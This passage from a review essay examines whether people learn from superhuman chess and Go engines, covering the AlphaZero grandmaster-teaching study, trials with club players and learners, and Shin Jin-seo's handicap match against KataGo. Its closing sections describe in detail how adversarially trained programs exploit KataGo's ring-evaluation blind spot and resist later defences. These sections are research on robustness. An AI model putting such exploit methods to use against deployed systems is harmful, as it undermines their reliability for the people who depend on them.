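The grandmaster called that pawn advance "not natural". The pawn helps protect White's king on b1. In AlphaZero's main line, White pushes it five moves after the queen move and lets Black's queen capture it with check, and the king steps into the corner. White loses a pawn and some of the king's shelter but opens the position when Black is badly placed for it. White later gives up a knight as well and comes out ahead.

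Schut and colleagues see the same pattern in both puzzles, with White playing a quiet move that improves a piece's position and prepares an unusual sacrifice for long-term benefit. But a strong player could say the same of many plans unrelated to this concept vector.

We can't tell from the two puzzles solved after the teaching whether the player found the common element. If a player had a 25% chance of solving any puzzle, with or without teaching, the chance of solving none of the first four and at least two of the next four would be about 8%. Among 13 concepts, we would expect to see this about once by luck.

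### Space over material

The players did worse on two concepts after the teaching. One involved prioritizing space (territory) over material (the total value of the pieces on the board). The preprint's examples include 33.g4 and 18.a4, pawn advances on opposite sides of the board. Advancing a pawn takes squares away from the opponent and leaves more room behind it, but may lose a pawn or leave a weakness that the opponent can attack.

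Every grandmaster knows that one can give up material for space, but it is hard to judge whether the space is worth the material in a given position. AlphaZero's solutions show positions where it favored the trade, but not the rule it used, and four examples may be too few to infer that rule. Schut and colleagues suspect that people give more weight to material than AlphaZero does and that long experience tells them which ideas fit which positions. An hour of study could easily leave such habits unchanged.

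The lower score may also have been bad luck. If the teaching worked equally well for every concept and raised the chance of solving a puzzle from 25% to 46%, we would still expect about eight of the 13 concepts to go up, three to stay the same and two to go down, because there were only four puzzles before the teaching and four after. The researchers found exactly those numbers. We therefore can't tell from the scores which concepts people can learn, and we can't conclude that the bishop and queen moves are teachable while the pawn advances are too alien for people.

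### Moves the players considered and rejected

The preprint mentions overthinking as one reason players missed puzzles. In some cases they had considered AlphaZero's move but rejected it, because they either misjudged it or judged it differently from AlphaZero.

The Lichess post raises a broader objection. Its author thinks that people often know a concept and spot it in a position but miss a critical move somewhere in the variations, and that weighing several ideas is often harder than finding them. The grandmaster may have known about provoking a pawn to h6 and rejected 9.Bg5 only because the queen sacrifice four moves later was too hard to see. If so, AlphaZero was better at calculation but had no new concept to teach the grandmaster.

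This is a good objection to the claim that the concepts were new to chess players, but a weaker one to the claim that the players learned something, since nobody becomes much better at calculating in an hour. If the improvement was real, the players probably got better at choosing which moves to calculate. A player who has just seen several quiet moves followed by surprising sacrifices will consider such moves more carefully in the next position.

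Schut and colleagues similarly say that the individual elements are familiar, and that the novelty is in how AlphaZero combines them or applies them in positions where people would not think to do so. By this account, the grandmasters had to learn when an old idea applies. This knowledge is valuable but hard to distinguish from a general willingness to consider odd moves.

### No comparison group

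That general willingness is the most serious alternative explanation. By the last phase, the players had seen a dozen or more of AlphaZero's answers and knew what kind of test they were taking, so they could have expected the natural move to be wrong and looked for a stranger one. Their scores would then have risen even if they had learned nothing about the particular concepts.

Schut and colleagues raise this possibility and call it priming. They reply that players at this level always look for moves that aren't obvious, so a few examples should influence them less than weaker players. This is plausible for chess in general, but even a world champion can learn what kind of move tends to solve a particular set of puzzles, and none of the four had practice with this set. The student networks are another reason for doubt, because those that trained on one concept also improved on random positions.

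A control condition would have helped separate learning from priming. The researchers could have tested each grandmaster on two concepts that AlphaZero's lines had illustrated and two that the lines had not. Priming should raise scores on all four concepts, while learning should raise scores only on the two taught. Such comparisons are feasible at lower levels of chess. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) taught learners two basic tactics and compared useful explanations with no explanation and with placebo explanations, which look like reasons but contain no useful information.

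*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) uses a demanding standard called ultra-strong machine learning, which a system meets if it can communicate what it has learned so that people perform measurably better than they would by studying the data on their own. Applying this standard to the grandmasters would require a control group that spent another hour on the same puzzles without seeing the solutions, because some of the improvement might come from thinking longer about such positions.

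A smaller problem is that players solved different puzzles before and after the teaching, and some puzzles are harder than others, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge. But chance decided which puzzles came first, so differences in difficulty were as likely to hide an improvement as to create the appearance of one, and the wide range of 3 to 39 points already allows for much of this. With more players per concept, half could have started with one set and half with the other. The researchers preferred to give every player different concepts because they could not know in advance which ones people would be able to learn.

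A study large enough to rule out priming would need many more players. Suppose priming alone raises the success rate to 35% and learning the concept raises it to 46%. Researchers would need about 310 puzzle results each for taught and untaught concepts to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. With 12 of each per player, that takes 26 players. Each would have to give five hours or more, and there aren't 26 world champions available to do that, so the study would have to include ordinary grandmasters or masters. Schut and colleagues think weaker players may need a different kind of teaching, which would make it a somewhat different experiment.

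### AlphaZero as the judge

A puzzle counted as solved only if the player chose AlphaZero's move. The researchers did not remove positions in which another move was nearly as good, so a grandmaster who chose that move got no credit. A grandmaster could also score higher by learning to guess AlphaZero's moves, without playing better.

AlphaZero and the players also have different aims. One grandmaster objected that a move of AlphaZero's was wrong "practically", which in chess usually means that it is a poor choice for a game between people. A plan that requires ten precise moves, for example, is risky for someone who may miss one of them. Schut and colleagues give a related reason why people and AlphaZero play differently. AlphaZero was trained to find the best move against perfect replies, whereas a person can take advantage of an opponent's fatigue, weaknesses or lack of time.

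As with the student networks, an independent engine could grade the moves instead, giving nearly full credit to nearly perfect alternatives. The researchers could also use only positions in which one move is clearly best. They have published all the puzzles, so others can check how many had good alternatives. But they have withheld each player's answers to protect privacy, so nobody else can regrade them.

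### No later test and no games

The study doesn't show how long any improvement lasted. In the final phase, the researchers tested the players after they had studied the solutions, but did not test them again weeks or months later. The researchers suggest that unlimited study time might have led to deeper insights.

The researchers didn't test the players in games either. Players solving a puzzle know there is something to find, but during a game they get no hint to look for an unusual move and have perhaps three minutes to decide. A player might find AlphaZero's move in a puzzle and never think to look for it in a game. The players' later tournament games would provide little evidence of what they learned, since each concept applies to few positions and all four players also study with other engines.

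### Recognizing a concept without being able to state it

The last phase used positions the players had not studied, so they couldn't succeed just by remembering AlphaZero's moves. If the improvement is real, it counts as transfer, but the test covered only half of what transfer requires. Every puzzle was an example of a concept the player had studied. None was a similar position in which the concept fails, so the players never had to show that they knew when not to use it.

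The study offers even less evidence that the players could explain the concepts. Their reasons did affect their scores, which is an advantage over most studies of game records. But a player can give a correct reason for one move without knowing what concept connects it to three others. Nobody asked the grandmasters to define a concept and then checked the definition against new positions. Someone also had to judge whether a player's reasoning was right, and if the judge knew which phase an answer came from, hopes for the experiment could have influenced the grading.

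The players' comments were mostly favorable. They called the ideas "clever" and "something new", and one said after seeing AlphaZero's solution that the idea was "hard to spot". These comments show that the moves surprised and impressed the players, but they are weak evidence of understanding, because the players knew the moves came from a famous engine. Kasparov and his helpers had found deep logic in a move that Deep Blue chose at random.

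*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) shows how one could test a stated concept. The researchers asked language models to explain why Stockfish rates one move above another. Each explanation had to include a rule that a computer could check, such as "Black has a pawn on d6". They then applied the rule to 24 new positions in three groups of eight. Positions in the first group followed from the better move and kept its advantage, and those in the second followed from the weaker move. Those in the third also followed from the better move, but a later mistake lost the advantage. The third group looks much like the first, so it exposes rules that depend on irrelevant details. A rule's score is its lowest accuracy across the three groups.

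When Press and Golubev simply asked the eight models for explanations, the models averaged between 3% and 17%. The researchers then had the models build a collection of general rules by testing candidates on 200,000 positions, and chose from it the rules that best fitted each move. This raised the averages to between 17% and 30%, still below the average of about 35% for a rule that answered at random for every position. Some rules from simple prompting scored zero because they fitted the examples the models had seen but also held in every position where a later mistake had thrown the advantage away.

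Fifteen titled players also compared explanations from the two methods. They preferred those based on the collected rules in 60% of 232 choices, but the 95% interval is 49% to 71%, so they may have had no real preference. When two players judged the same pair, they agreed only 63% of the time. With this much disagreement among masters, a grandmaster's approval is not enough to show that an explanation is right.

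Press and Golubev's test would suit the concepts taught to the grandmasters, although the two did not teach anyone themselves. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, a player could write down when the plan behind a concept works. Researchers could turn that statement into a rule and try it on new positions, including some in which a small change ruins the plan. If the rule passed, that would be good evidence that the player could explain the concept, even if the explanation differed from what AlphaZero's network computes.

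### Follow-ups since 2025

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with grandmasters by the end of 2026. Researchers without access to AlphaZero could extract concepts from Leela Chess Zero in the same way and teach those.

A later paper by Lin and colleagues cites the result as a finding that people can learn concepts unique to the machine, but doesn't mention that the evidence comes from four people. Lomasov and colleagues point out that the search for concepts covered only standard chess positions. The network they studied plays at grandmaster level in standard chess but close to amateur level in Chess960, where the pieces start on shuffled squares. If AlphaZero's concepts depend as heavily on familiar arrangements, grandmasters may not be able to use them in positions very different from those in which they learned them.

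To improve the teaching, Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero, so that they can see from its replies why an idea fails. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, which shares an author with the grandmaster study, imagines a version of AlphaZero that can hold a conversation. It would work out what a player already understands, give a new concept a made-up name such as "super_chess_37", choose puzzles just beyond the player's current ability, and answer questions along the way.

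Nobody has built a tutor for this purpose. A trial of one should compare it with how grandmasters already study, which includes trying any move they like against Stockfish or Leela and seeing the reply. Schut and colleagues did not make that comparison, so we don't know whether an hour with concepts selected from AlphaZero's network teaches a grandmaster more than an hour with an ordinary engine.

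## Controlled experiments with ordinary learners

Ordinary learners are easier to recruit than professionals. Researchers can randomly assign them to different kinds of help, then test everyone without it. Random assignment avoids the main difficulty with Riedl and Bogert's Lichess data, in which players chose whether to ask for feedback.

### A button that reveals the best move

Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani tested two ways of giving chess players engine help in *Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning* (2025). According to Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, their trial had 216 chess club members. All had trained for at least a year, and about half were 18 or younger. They practised online at home for 12 weeks and could earn bonuses of up to $150.

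Everyone played against an engine set to their own level. The platform's website, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, describes two kinds of help. At critical moments, the program told every player that there was an optimal move to find, but didn't show it. After the player moved, it either confirmed the choice or revealed the missed move and explained why it mattered. One randomly chosen group also had a button that revealed the best move at any time, with the idea behind it and a likely continuation.

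Over the 12 weeks, players without the button improved by 64% and players with it by 30%, Poulidis reports in INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*. If both groups started level, the players with the button finished about 21% behind. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?*, based on an interview with Hamsa Bastani, reports that differences remained in tests several weeks later.

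During training, the button seemed to work. Players who had it did better in their practice games at first, though the others eventually caught up. The players with the button also came to depend on it, pressing it about five times a game in the first week and 11 times, or once every three or four moves, by the last week.

Poulidis gives two reasons why they learned less. One is that the button spared them the search for a move. Asking for help hurt learning when the position was hard but within the player's reach, and had little effect when it was trivial or hopelessly difficult. This makes sense, because players lose nothing by skipping a search that would have failed or been too easy to teach them anything. But the players chose when to press the button, so this part of the analysis isn't based on random assignment.

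The other reason is that players with the button played 24% fewer training games. Many said using it made a win feel less like their own. If learning were proportional to the number of games, playing 24% fewer would have cut the gain from 64% to about 49%. That drop is less than half of the difference between the groups, so most of the difference must have come from what players did during each game.

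Players with the button knew they were overusing it. One told the researchers, "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on." When asked which training they would choose in future, 40% of these players picked a version with no tips, the most popular answer in the group. Stronger players overused the button too. Having it hurt learning less among players who had spent more hours a week on chess before the trial, but they still learned less than similar players without it.

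The trial shows that the timing of engine help matters a great deal. Players without the button had to choose a move before they could see the engine's, as professionals do when they play a game and then review it with an open-source analysis tool. The trial doesn't show that engine help is bad for learning, since both groups had an engine's feedback throughout. Glessmer reports that both also improved more than students who had no access to the platform, but that comparison is weaker because people who sign up for 12 weeks of training may be keener than those who don't.

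Studies outside chess suggest the same thing, though the amount of evidence varies. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), which involved two of the same researchers, reports a study of about 1,000 high-school students in mathematics. According to a summary of the paper, students who had practised with an ordinary chatbot did 17% worse in an exam without it than students who had practised without AI, but a tutoring version with safeguards almost eliminated the harm.

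*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) used logic puzzles and varied the price of AI help. Between the tests before and after practice, reward rates rose by 1.95 for people with no AI, 1.66 for those with expensive help, and 1.32 for those with cheap help. This order is consistent with the chess trial, but the difference between no help and cheap help could easily be chance (t = 1.30).

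### Tutors that teach how to decide

An automated tutor can teach a strategy for making decisions, rather than just the best move in one position, if a computer has found a strategy worth teaching. Frederick Callaway and colleagues built such a tutor for *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies* (2022). Participants planned a route where each stop carried a hidden gain or loss, and they had to pay to uncover a stop before setting off. An algorithm worked out which stops were worth uncovering and in what order.

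In one version of the task, the early stops revealed little about what came later, so the best strategy was to inspect the possible destinations first. People tend to look at the next step instead. The tutor taught the better strategy, which no person had designed, by giving feedback on each choice of what to uncover, not just on the final route. People who practised with the tutor planned better than people who had conventional training, and the benefit lasted and transferred to a harder task.

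Go and chess engines don't give this kind of feedback. They show that a move was bad, but not which part of the board the player should have examined before choosing it. An engine's search records what it examined, but no one could imitate a search through thousands of continuations. A Go tutor would first need a method of examining the board that suits people's much smaller capacity for calculation.

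*Discovering the curriculum with AI* (2024) applied a similar method to choosing between projects, comparing the tutor with no tutor and with a dummy tutor. The typical person with the real tutor scored higher on decision quality than about 64% of those with no tutor (an effect of 0.35 standard deviations). The effect was larger on how closely people followed the computer's strategy, where the figure was about 72% (0.58 standard deviations).

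Without the tutor, people did about as well as a strategy that gathered information at random. They still learned some parts of the task on their own. For example, people switched projects correctly in 65% of the test trials with or without the tutor.

### Handing a machine's strategy down

Only some Go players study an engine closely enough to discover anything in its moves. The rest learn from other players, and a strategy can get lost as it passes from one player to the next. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) tested this with 1,155 people recruited online in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*.

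Each person made ten moves through a network of 12 points, collecting the reward on every link they used. Only the links from the current point were visible. The networks had a trap for cautious players. A player who always took the best reward on offer could get at most 200 points a move, or 2,000 in total. Links worth 400 existed, but to reach them one had to accept three losses of 50 on the way:

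3 × (−50) + 7 × 400 = 2,650

A simple learning program found this strategy in about five minutes by practising on 1,000 networks. The researchers then set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three of the eight first-generation players were copies of the program. From the second generation on, each person saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and picked one to learn from, without knowing whether it was a machine. The learner watched that player solve four networks, repeated the moves, tried each network alone and saw how the two solutions compared. Then the learner solved four new networks for the next generation to watch.

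Among 600 people in the populations without machines, one discovered the strategy and four others learned it from that person. Of the 15 populations that started with machines, nine still had the strategy in the last generation, three human generations after anyone had last seen a machine play, and six had lost it. Nobody met the same network twice, so memorising a route was useless, and those who kept the strategy must have applied it to new networks.

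A population counted as having kept the strategy if it had even one good player in each generation, so average scores are more informative. In the generation that learned directly from the machines, people in mixed populations scored about 405 points more than people in the others. Three generations later, the difference was 229. If nine of the 15 populations had kept the whole advantage and six had lost all of it, the difference would have been 243, so the populations that kept the strategy seem to have kept most of the advantage too.

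It probably died out even though some learners saw it. Even if only one of the eight players in a generation still used it, each learner had a five in eight chance of being offered that player, so the chance that all eight learners missed out was (3/8)^8, or less than one in 2,000. And 87% of learners picked the best scorer they were offered. Most losses must have happened when learners watched the right player but didn't grasp what they had seen, or grasped it but didn't manage to use it.

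Many did grasp it. The researchers asked everyone to write down their strategy, and 30 to 50% of people in each generation of the mixed populations mentioned deliberately accepting losses, compared with almost nobody in the other populations. These notes were not passed on, so people had worked out the reason from the moves alone.

*Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, the 2022 paper that also compared an engine with old Go games, reports an earlier experiment by the same group. People solved a similar planning task in chains, each learning from the player before. Those who came directly after an algorithm did better, but the gain soon disappeared down the chain as people returned to their usual preferences. One person who doesn't understand the strategy is enough to end it in a chain. The later experiment gave each generation eight chances to preserve the strategy,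 and learners could use scores to decide whom to watch.

Brinkmann and colleagues also chose the later task to be learnable. In pilot experiments, people found the simple strategies without help from machines, while strategies that required a long, exact series of moves were too difficult to learn and pass on, so the researchers chose a task between these extremes. The nine successes in 15 therefore show that people can adopt and preserve an unfamiliar strategy, but not how many of a machine's discoveries are of that kind. The strategy in this task can be summed up as "accept losses early", but nobody has found such a clear reason for AlphaGo's move 37.

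### Engine moves explained in English

The learners in the network experiment had only moves to learn from. Dharna and colleagues hope that people will learn faster from superhuman programs now that language models can explain their reasoning in English. Their example is LoGos, a language model that plays Go at about the level of a professional and analyses the position in words before it moves. In *Mixing Expert Knowledge*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) trained it on ten million positions analysed by KataGo, 100,000 human comments on Go positions, and worked solutions to mathematics and programming problems. They then trained it further by rewarding it for moves that KataGo ranked highly and for accurate estimates of the win rate.

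Because that reward didn't depend on the reasons, LoGos could earn full marks for a good move with a bad explanation. QUEEN, described in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026), has a similar problem. It connects a Leela network to a small language model and plays at about the level of a typical grandmaster. To produce better explanations, it analyses the positions after its most promising moves and combines the results into a comparison, so its reasons at least come from looking ahead. But the researchers judged the explanations by QUEEN's playing strength, its success with puzzles and other language models' ratings of their coherence, none of which shows whether the explanations teach a reader anything.

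Two studies give good reason to distrust fluent explanations. In *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, Parfenova (2026) tested whether a model could identify a move from another language model's explanation of it, using 200 endgame puzzles. The model did this easily until she removed direct hints at the move. It then did only slightly better with the explanations than with the position alone. Language models' explanations also did badly in Press and Golubev's rule test.

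People can use a written explanation if it contains the engine's actual plan. In *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, Cui, Ling and Ng (2026) gave 30 university students puzzles from a children's chess book. The students attempted some puzzles without help, some with the book's solution, and some with a description that a language model had written from Stockfish's analysis. The score was the chance of winning from the final position, and perfect play would have earned 0.722. The opponent played either the engine's best replies or, in a harsher test, whichever of three good replies the student handled worst.

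| | No help | Book's solution | Model's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best replies | 0.452 | 0.573 | 0.604 |
| Worst of three replies for the student | 0.437 | 0.531 | 0.513 |

Against the best replies, the model's description closed 56% of the gap to perfect play. In the harsher test it closed only 27%, and the book did slightly better. The model's text described the expected line well but prepared students less well for departures from it, a weakness it shares with memorised openings. The students had the description in front of them as they played, so the experiment measures how well the text communicates a plan. It doesn't show whether they would play better the next day without it.

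In *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance*, Das and Chernova (2020) randomly divided 60 chess beginners into four groups. On each of three days, everyone played three short endgames alone, three with their group's form of help, and three more alone. The first group got no help. The second saw the engine's best move highlighted. The third also got a written reason for the move, taken from the largest terms in Stockfish's evaluation formula. The fourth got all of this plus reasons a chess player would add, such as a capture, a check or an approaching checkmate.

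Neither seeing the best move nor seeing the reasons from the formula made people significantly better than practising alone. Only the group given the fuller reasons clearly did better than those who only practised, both in games won and in the quality of its moves. It also won more games than the group that saw only the moves, but its moves were not significantly better than that group's.

With about 15 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit from the other kinds of help. The fuller reasons may also help less outside these endgames, which were winnable in fewer than five moves. A beginner who learns to look for checkmate will win more of those, whatever else the explanations contain. The method also no longer works on the current Stockfish, which has no formula to take the reasons from.

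Das and Chernova also asked the players each day whether they thought they had improved. On the first day, the group with the fuller reasons was already more positive than the groups without written reasons, though no group was playing better yet. On the first two days, the people who got reasons from the formula alone also felt they had improved more than people who practised alone, but their results never showed greater improvement. Explanations can make learners feel that they are learning before they have learned anything, or when they aren't learning at all, so a survey of user satisfaction can't replace a test with the explanations switched off.

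### From beginners to professionals

The results of these experiments are consistent if learning depends on how much of the work the learner still has to do. In the chess-club trial, players had to look for a move before the engine showed them one. In the network task, people watched someone else's solution, but then had to solve the same network and new ones themselves. Learners who are only shown a highlighted move don't have to do either. Explanations in words helped beginners who would otherwise have seen only the move, but people in the network task worked out the reason without them, because the same simple idea worked in every example and the scores made its value obvious.

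A Go professional rarely has such clear examples. The engine rates one opening move slightly better than another, but doesn't show what several good moves have in common. On this view, professionals would learn most easily from moves that recur in similar form, such as the early 3-3 invasion.

I expect the findings about how to study to apply to professionals better than the findings about what people can learn. Skill did not protect club players from overusing the button, and a professional preparing an opening can look up the engine's answer just as easily. Professionals have far stronger reasons to resist, though, and the more dedicated club players lost less. Professionals also have years to learn what volunteers in the network experiment had to pick up in a typical 14 minutes. The volunteers in the pilots could not manage a long, exact series of moves, but learning one is routine for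 a professional who memorises corner sequences.

The beginners' successes are no easier to apply to professionals. Their explanations consisted of checks, captures and checkmates, which any coach could have taught them. Professionals already know every concept that has a name and need help with those that don't, which neither a coach nor a language model can reliably explain.

A Go academy could test the advice about timing on students close to professional level. Half of them, chosen at random, would write down their own move and their reason for it before seeing the engine's analysis. The other half would see the analysis at once, as most players do now. After a few months, all of them would play unfamiliar middle-game positions without the engine.

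## Matches against engines: the gap that remains and the engines' blind spots

A game between a person and an engine can be judged by its result, without using an engine to grade the moves. But when the engine wins nearly every game played without a handicap, the results reveal little about the size of the gap in strength, so Go players use handicap stones. The weaker player takes Black and places extra stones on the board before White's first move. The number of stones needed to balance the game measures the gap.

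### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, played three games against KataGo with two handicap stones. He said he chose two because he thought an even game was impossible to win, three stones would favour him, and two were worth a try (Lee Ha-young [이], 2026, *“2점 깔고 도전합니다”... 신진서 9단이 ‘3억+제네시스’ 걸고 AI 카타고와 벌이는 세기의 대결*).

Shin also had far more time. He got five hours per game and then 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had to play every move within 20 seconds. It also had to stop calculating during Shin's turns, according to the Yangcheng Evening News (羊城晚报), in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026).

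Shin's two-stone handicap gave him a lead of roughly 17 to 18 points before KataGo had played a move, and he could win by keeping just part of it. Guancha (观察者网, 2026), in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI*, puts the lead at 18.5 points and Shin's starting win rate at 99%. That win rate applies to games in which an engine plays both sides. Shin still lost the first game, resigning after 245 moves, as Lee Bok-jin (이, 2026) reports in *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*.

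For the second game, Shin chose the Flying Dagger, a corner sequence that spreads over a large part of the board. He planned to settle as much of the board as possible early, so that KataGo had less room to catch up. This was probably the sequence for which he had memorised KataGo's answers. Professionals make far more errors in the middle game than in the opening, so a player who starts with a lead benefits from playing out much of the board from memory. KataGo counterattacked in the middle game, and Shin said afterwards that at one point he had believed he was losing, but he won by 4.5 points.

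In the third game he avoided fights and took solid territory. At move 80 he attacked, and the stones he played in the attack helped him claim a large area between the upper side and the centre. He won by 11.5 points.

Shin had a good reason to avoid fights with KataGo. The Yangcheng Evening News explains that when an engine starts a fight or leaves a weak group undefended, its human opponent assumes that the engine already has an answer. Shin might have attacked such a group to find out whether a human opponent had one, but KataGo's judgement is usually right, so attacking would have put his lead at risk.

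The headline of Edaily's (이데일리) *AI 흉내보다 내 바둑 뒀다"...카타고 2연승 거둔 '인간 최강' 신진서* (2026) quotes Shin as saying he played his own Go instead of imitating AI. But he has studied with KataGo for years, so his own Go must already include much of what he learned from it.

### What three handicap games can measure

Judging by the final margins, KataGo gained about 13 points in the second game and about 7 in the third. In the first it must have made up the whole lead. These numbers are only a rough measure of strength, because a player who is ahead often gives up a few points for safety, and an engine that is behind may try unsound moves that put it further behind.

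Three games are also too few to precisely estimate Shin's chance of winning on these terms. His two wins give a 95% confidence interval of 9% to 99%. Even if his true chance were 25%, he would win at least two games out of three about 16% of the time.

Earlier results make the wins more impressive. Guancha, citing the newspaper Chosun Ilbo, reports that KataGo had overwhelmed professionals in previous two-stone games. It also says that most people in the Go world would have counted a single win as a success. But Shin is better than other professionals, and he had unusually good conditions. According to Jeong (정, 2026), in *알파고 이후 10년, 다시 만나는 인공지능과 인간 [세계바둑산책⑧]*, he had spent more than a month preparing the strategy that won him the second game. If preparation for this particular opponent explains the wins, the result is weaker evidence of how much he has improved at Go in general.

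Lee Sedol had played a similar match in December 2019 against HanDol, a South Korean engine. He won the first game with a two-stone handicap, lost an even game, and then lost with two stones. According to Kim's *Can't stop AI in Go*, Lee recalled other handicap games in 2026. He said that he had lost to an AI even with two stones, and had barely won when it had 20 seconds a move and he had unlimited time. Time limits like those in Shin's match may therefore help the human player considerably.

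Lee won one of two handicap games and Shin won two of three, but this is not good evidence that people have caught up a little. The players, the engines and the terms all differed, and with so few games the two results are practically the same.

The larger difficulty is that a match measures the gap between a person and an engine at one moment, and both change over time. Suppose the best players now need two stones for an even chance against the KataGo of 2026. If the best players of 2015 would have needed three, professionals have gained one stone, but if they would also have needed two, professionals have gained nothing. Shin's result would be the same in either case. There is no match from 2015 to compare it with, because no engine of this strength existed before 2016.

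The improvement in professionals' openings, as measured by engines, is also too small to show up in a match like this, since it is worth little more than one point of territory. If the final margin varies by about 10 points from game to game, reliably detecting a one-point improvement would take nearly 800 games, even if researchers knew the earlier average exactly.

Researchers could still create a baseline for measuring future progress. KataGo's old networks remain available, so professionals could play the same network every few years, with the same amount of search. If they needed fewer handicap stones each time, they would have improved against a fixed opponent. Some of the improvement might come from learning how that network plays, so the tests should include players who haven't practised against it.

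### A program trained to beat KataGo

PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* (2026) calls Shin the first human to defeat KataGo. Cheon (천, 2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, says more carefully that Shin was the first professional to beat it in an official game. People had already beaten KataGo without a handicap outside official competition by 2023, by exploiting a weakness that another program had found.

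Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained that program for *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). It played against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of against itself, and learned only from its own moves in those games. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The training rewarded it for finding any strategy that beat KataGo, whether or not that strategy would work against anyone else.

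The first version won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the computer rules in use. It beat KataGo 99.9% of the time, but only when KataGo played without tree search. To block this tactic, the researchers forbade KataGo to pass while a pass could still affect the result, then retrained the attacking program.

The second version found a more serious weakness. It leads KataGo to build a chain of stones that closes into a ring around some of the attacker's stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring from the outside. KataGo's network wrongly evaluates the ring as safe, so KataGo doesn't defend it in time, and the attacker captures the whole group. KataGo's estimated chance of winning stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses just one move before the capture.

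More search helps, but not enough:

| KataGo's playouts per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 playouts. At 10 million playouts, it takes over an hour per move on a good home computer. The search helps only partly, because the network can misjudge the ring again at the end of each line of play.

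The attacking program plays poor Go, and even amateurs beat it. Yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals, who beat amateurs. Elo ratings can't represent this circle because they put every player on a single scale.

### A person learns the attack

Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, studied the program's game records and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help during play. On the online server KGS, he won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot that other people had set up. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 playouts a move.

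Pelrine won even after giving the bot nine handicap stones. Wang and colleagues note that a professional with such a head start would win practically every game against any opponent. Handicap stones measure general strength only if neither side is exploiting a special weakness in the other. Shin is much stronger at Go than Pelrine, yet he needed two stones to compete with KataGo, while the handicap Pelrine gave would suggest he was at least nine stones stronger than the bot.

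Pelrine had to build the ring in new positions, so he couldn't just copy a sequence of moves. The same idea worked against engines other than the one the program had trained on, and other players have since used it to beat several more. These wins are clear evidence of transfer, and they don't depend on an engine's ratings of the moves.

Players can also explain it as the engine misjudging a group that forms a closed ring, and can use this to predict which positions the engine will get wrong. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) write in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that people can understand and repeat the attack, and can easily tell beginners how to defend against it. Wang and colleagues also compared a ring position with one that differed by a single stone, which broke the ring. In one of the network's later layers, a few groups of activations differed greatly between the two positions.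 This fits the explanation, but doesn't show exactly how the network makes the mistake.

A machine had therefore found a strategy that people had missed in years of studying and playing with KataGo, and a person then understood it well enough to use it. But the strategy was unusually easy to learn. It depends on one recognisable shape, and a successful attack ends with the capture of a large group, so the learner can see what the earlier moves were for. AlphaGo's move 37 had no such visible result. Moreover, Pelrine had learned about a weakness in engines, not a better way to play Go. The attack would usually fail against a competent person, who would notice the danger to the ring.

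### Attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its self-play games from ring positions. This worked well against the original attacker, which lost all 50 of its games against a May 2023 network that used just 32 playouts a move. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of its games against the same network at 4,096 playouts a move.

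Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. The first was nine rounds of alternately training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. KataGo's main developer had suggested that a convolutional network might judge a group's safety by a local method that fails on large groups. If so, a different type of network might not have the weakness.

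The table shows how new or retrained attackers did against each defence:

| Defence | Playouts per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, network of December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions, network of May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

The researchers had also trained the attacker for longer, so the rise from 47% in May 2023 to 65% in December doesn't mean KataGo had become easier to beat. The defences did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, for example, a separately trained attacker won 81% of its games when KataGo used 512 playouts a move, but only 4% when it used 4,096.

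All the attacks in the table still used rings. The rings differed in size and in the stones inside them, but a human player would consider these differences minor. KataGo had learned to handle the rings it trained on, but it handled slightly different ones poorly. A person who understands why the ring is in danger doesn't have this difficulty. An expert also reproduced attacks against the defended versions and the transformer by hand.

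Tseng and colleagues found another weakness, unrelated to rings. KataGo needlessly let its opponent capture two stones when its own recapture would break the rule against repeating an earlier position. An attacker that exploited this mistake won 91% of its games against the December 2023 network at 512 playouts a move, but did worse against deeper search.

The transformer had the same weakness, so the convolutional network is probably not the cause. The researchers suspect self-play. If both sides in a training game evaluate a ring as safe, neither has reason to attack it, and they never lose a game because of the mistake. The researchers suggest training against a much wider range of attackers, or using methods that train a population of different players.

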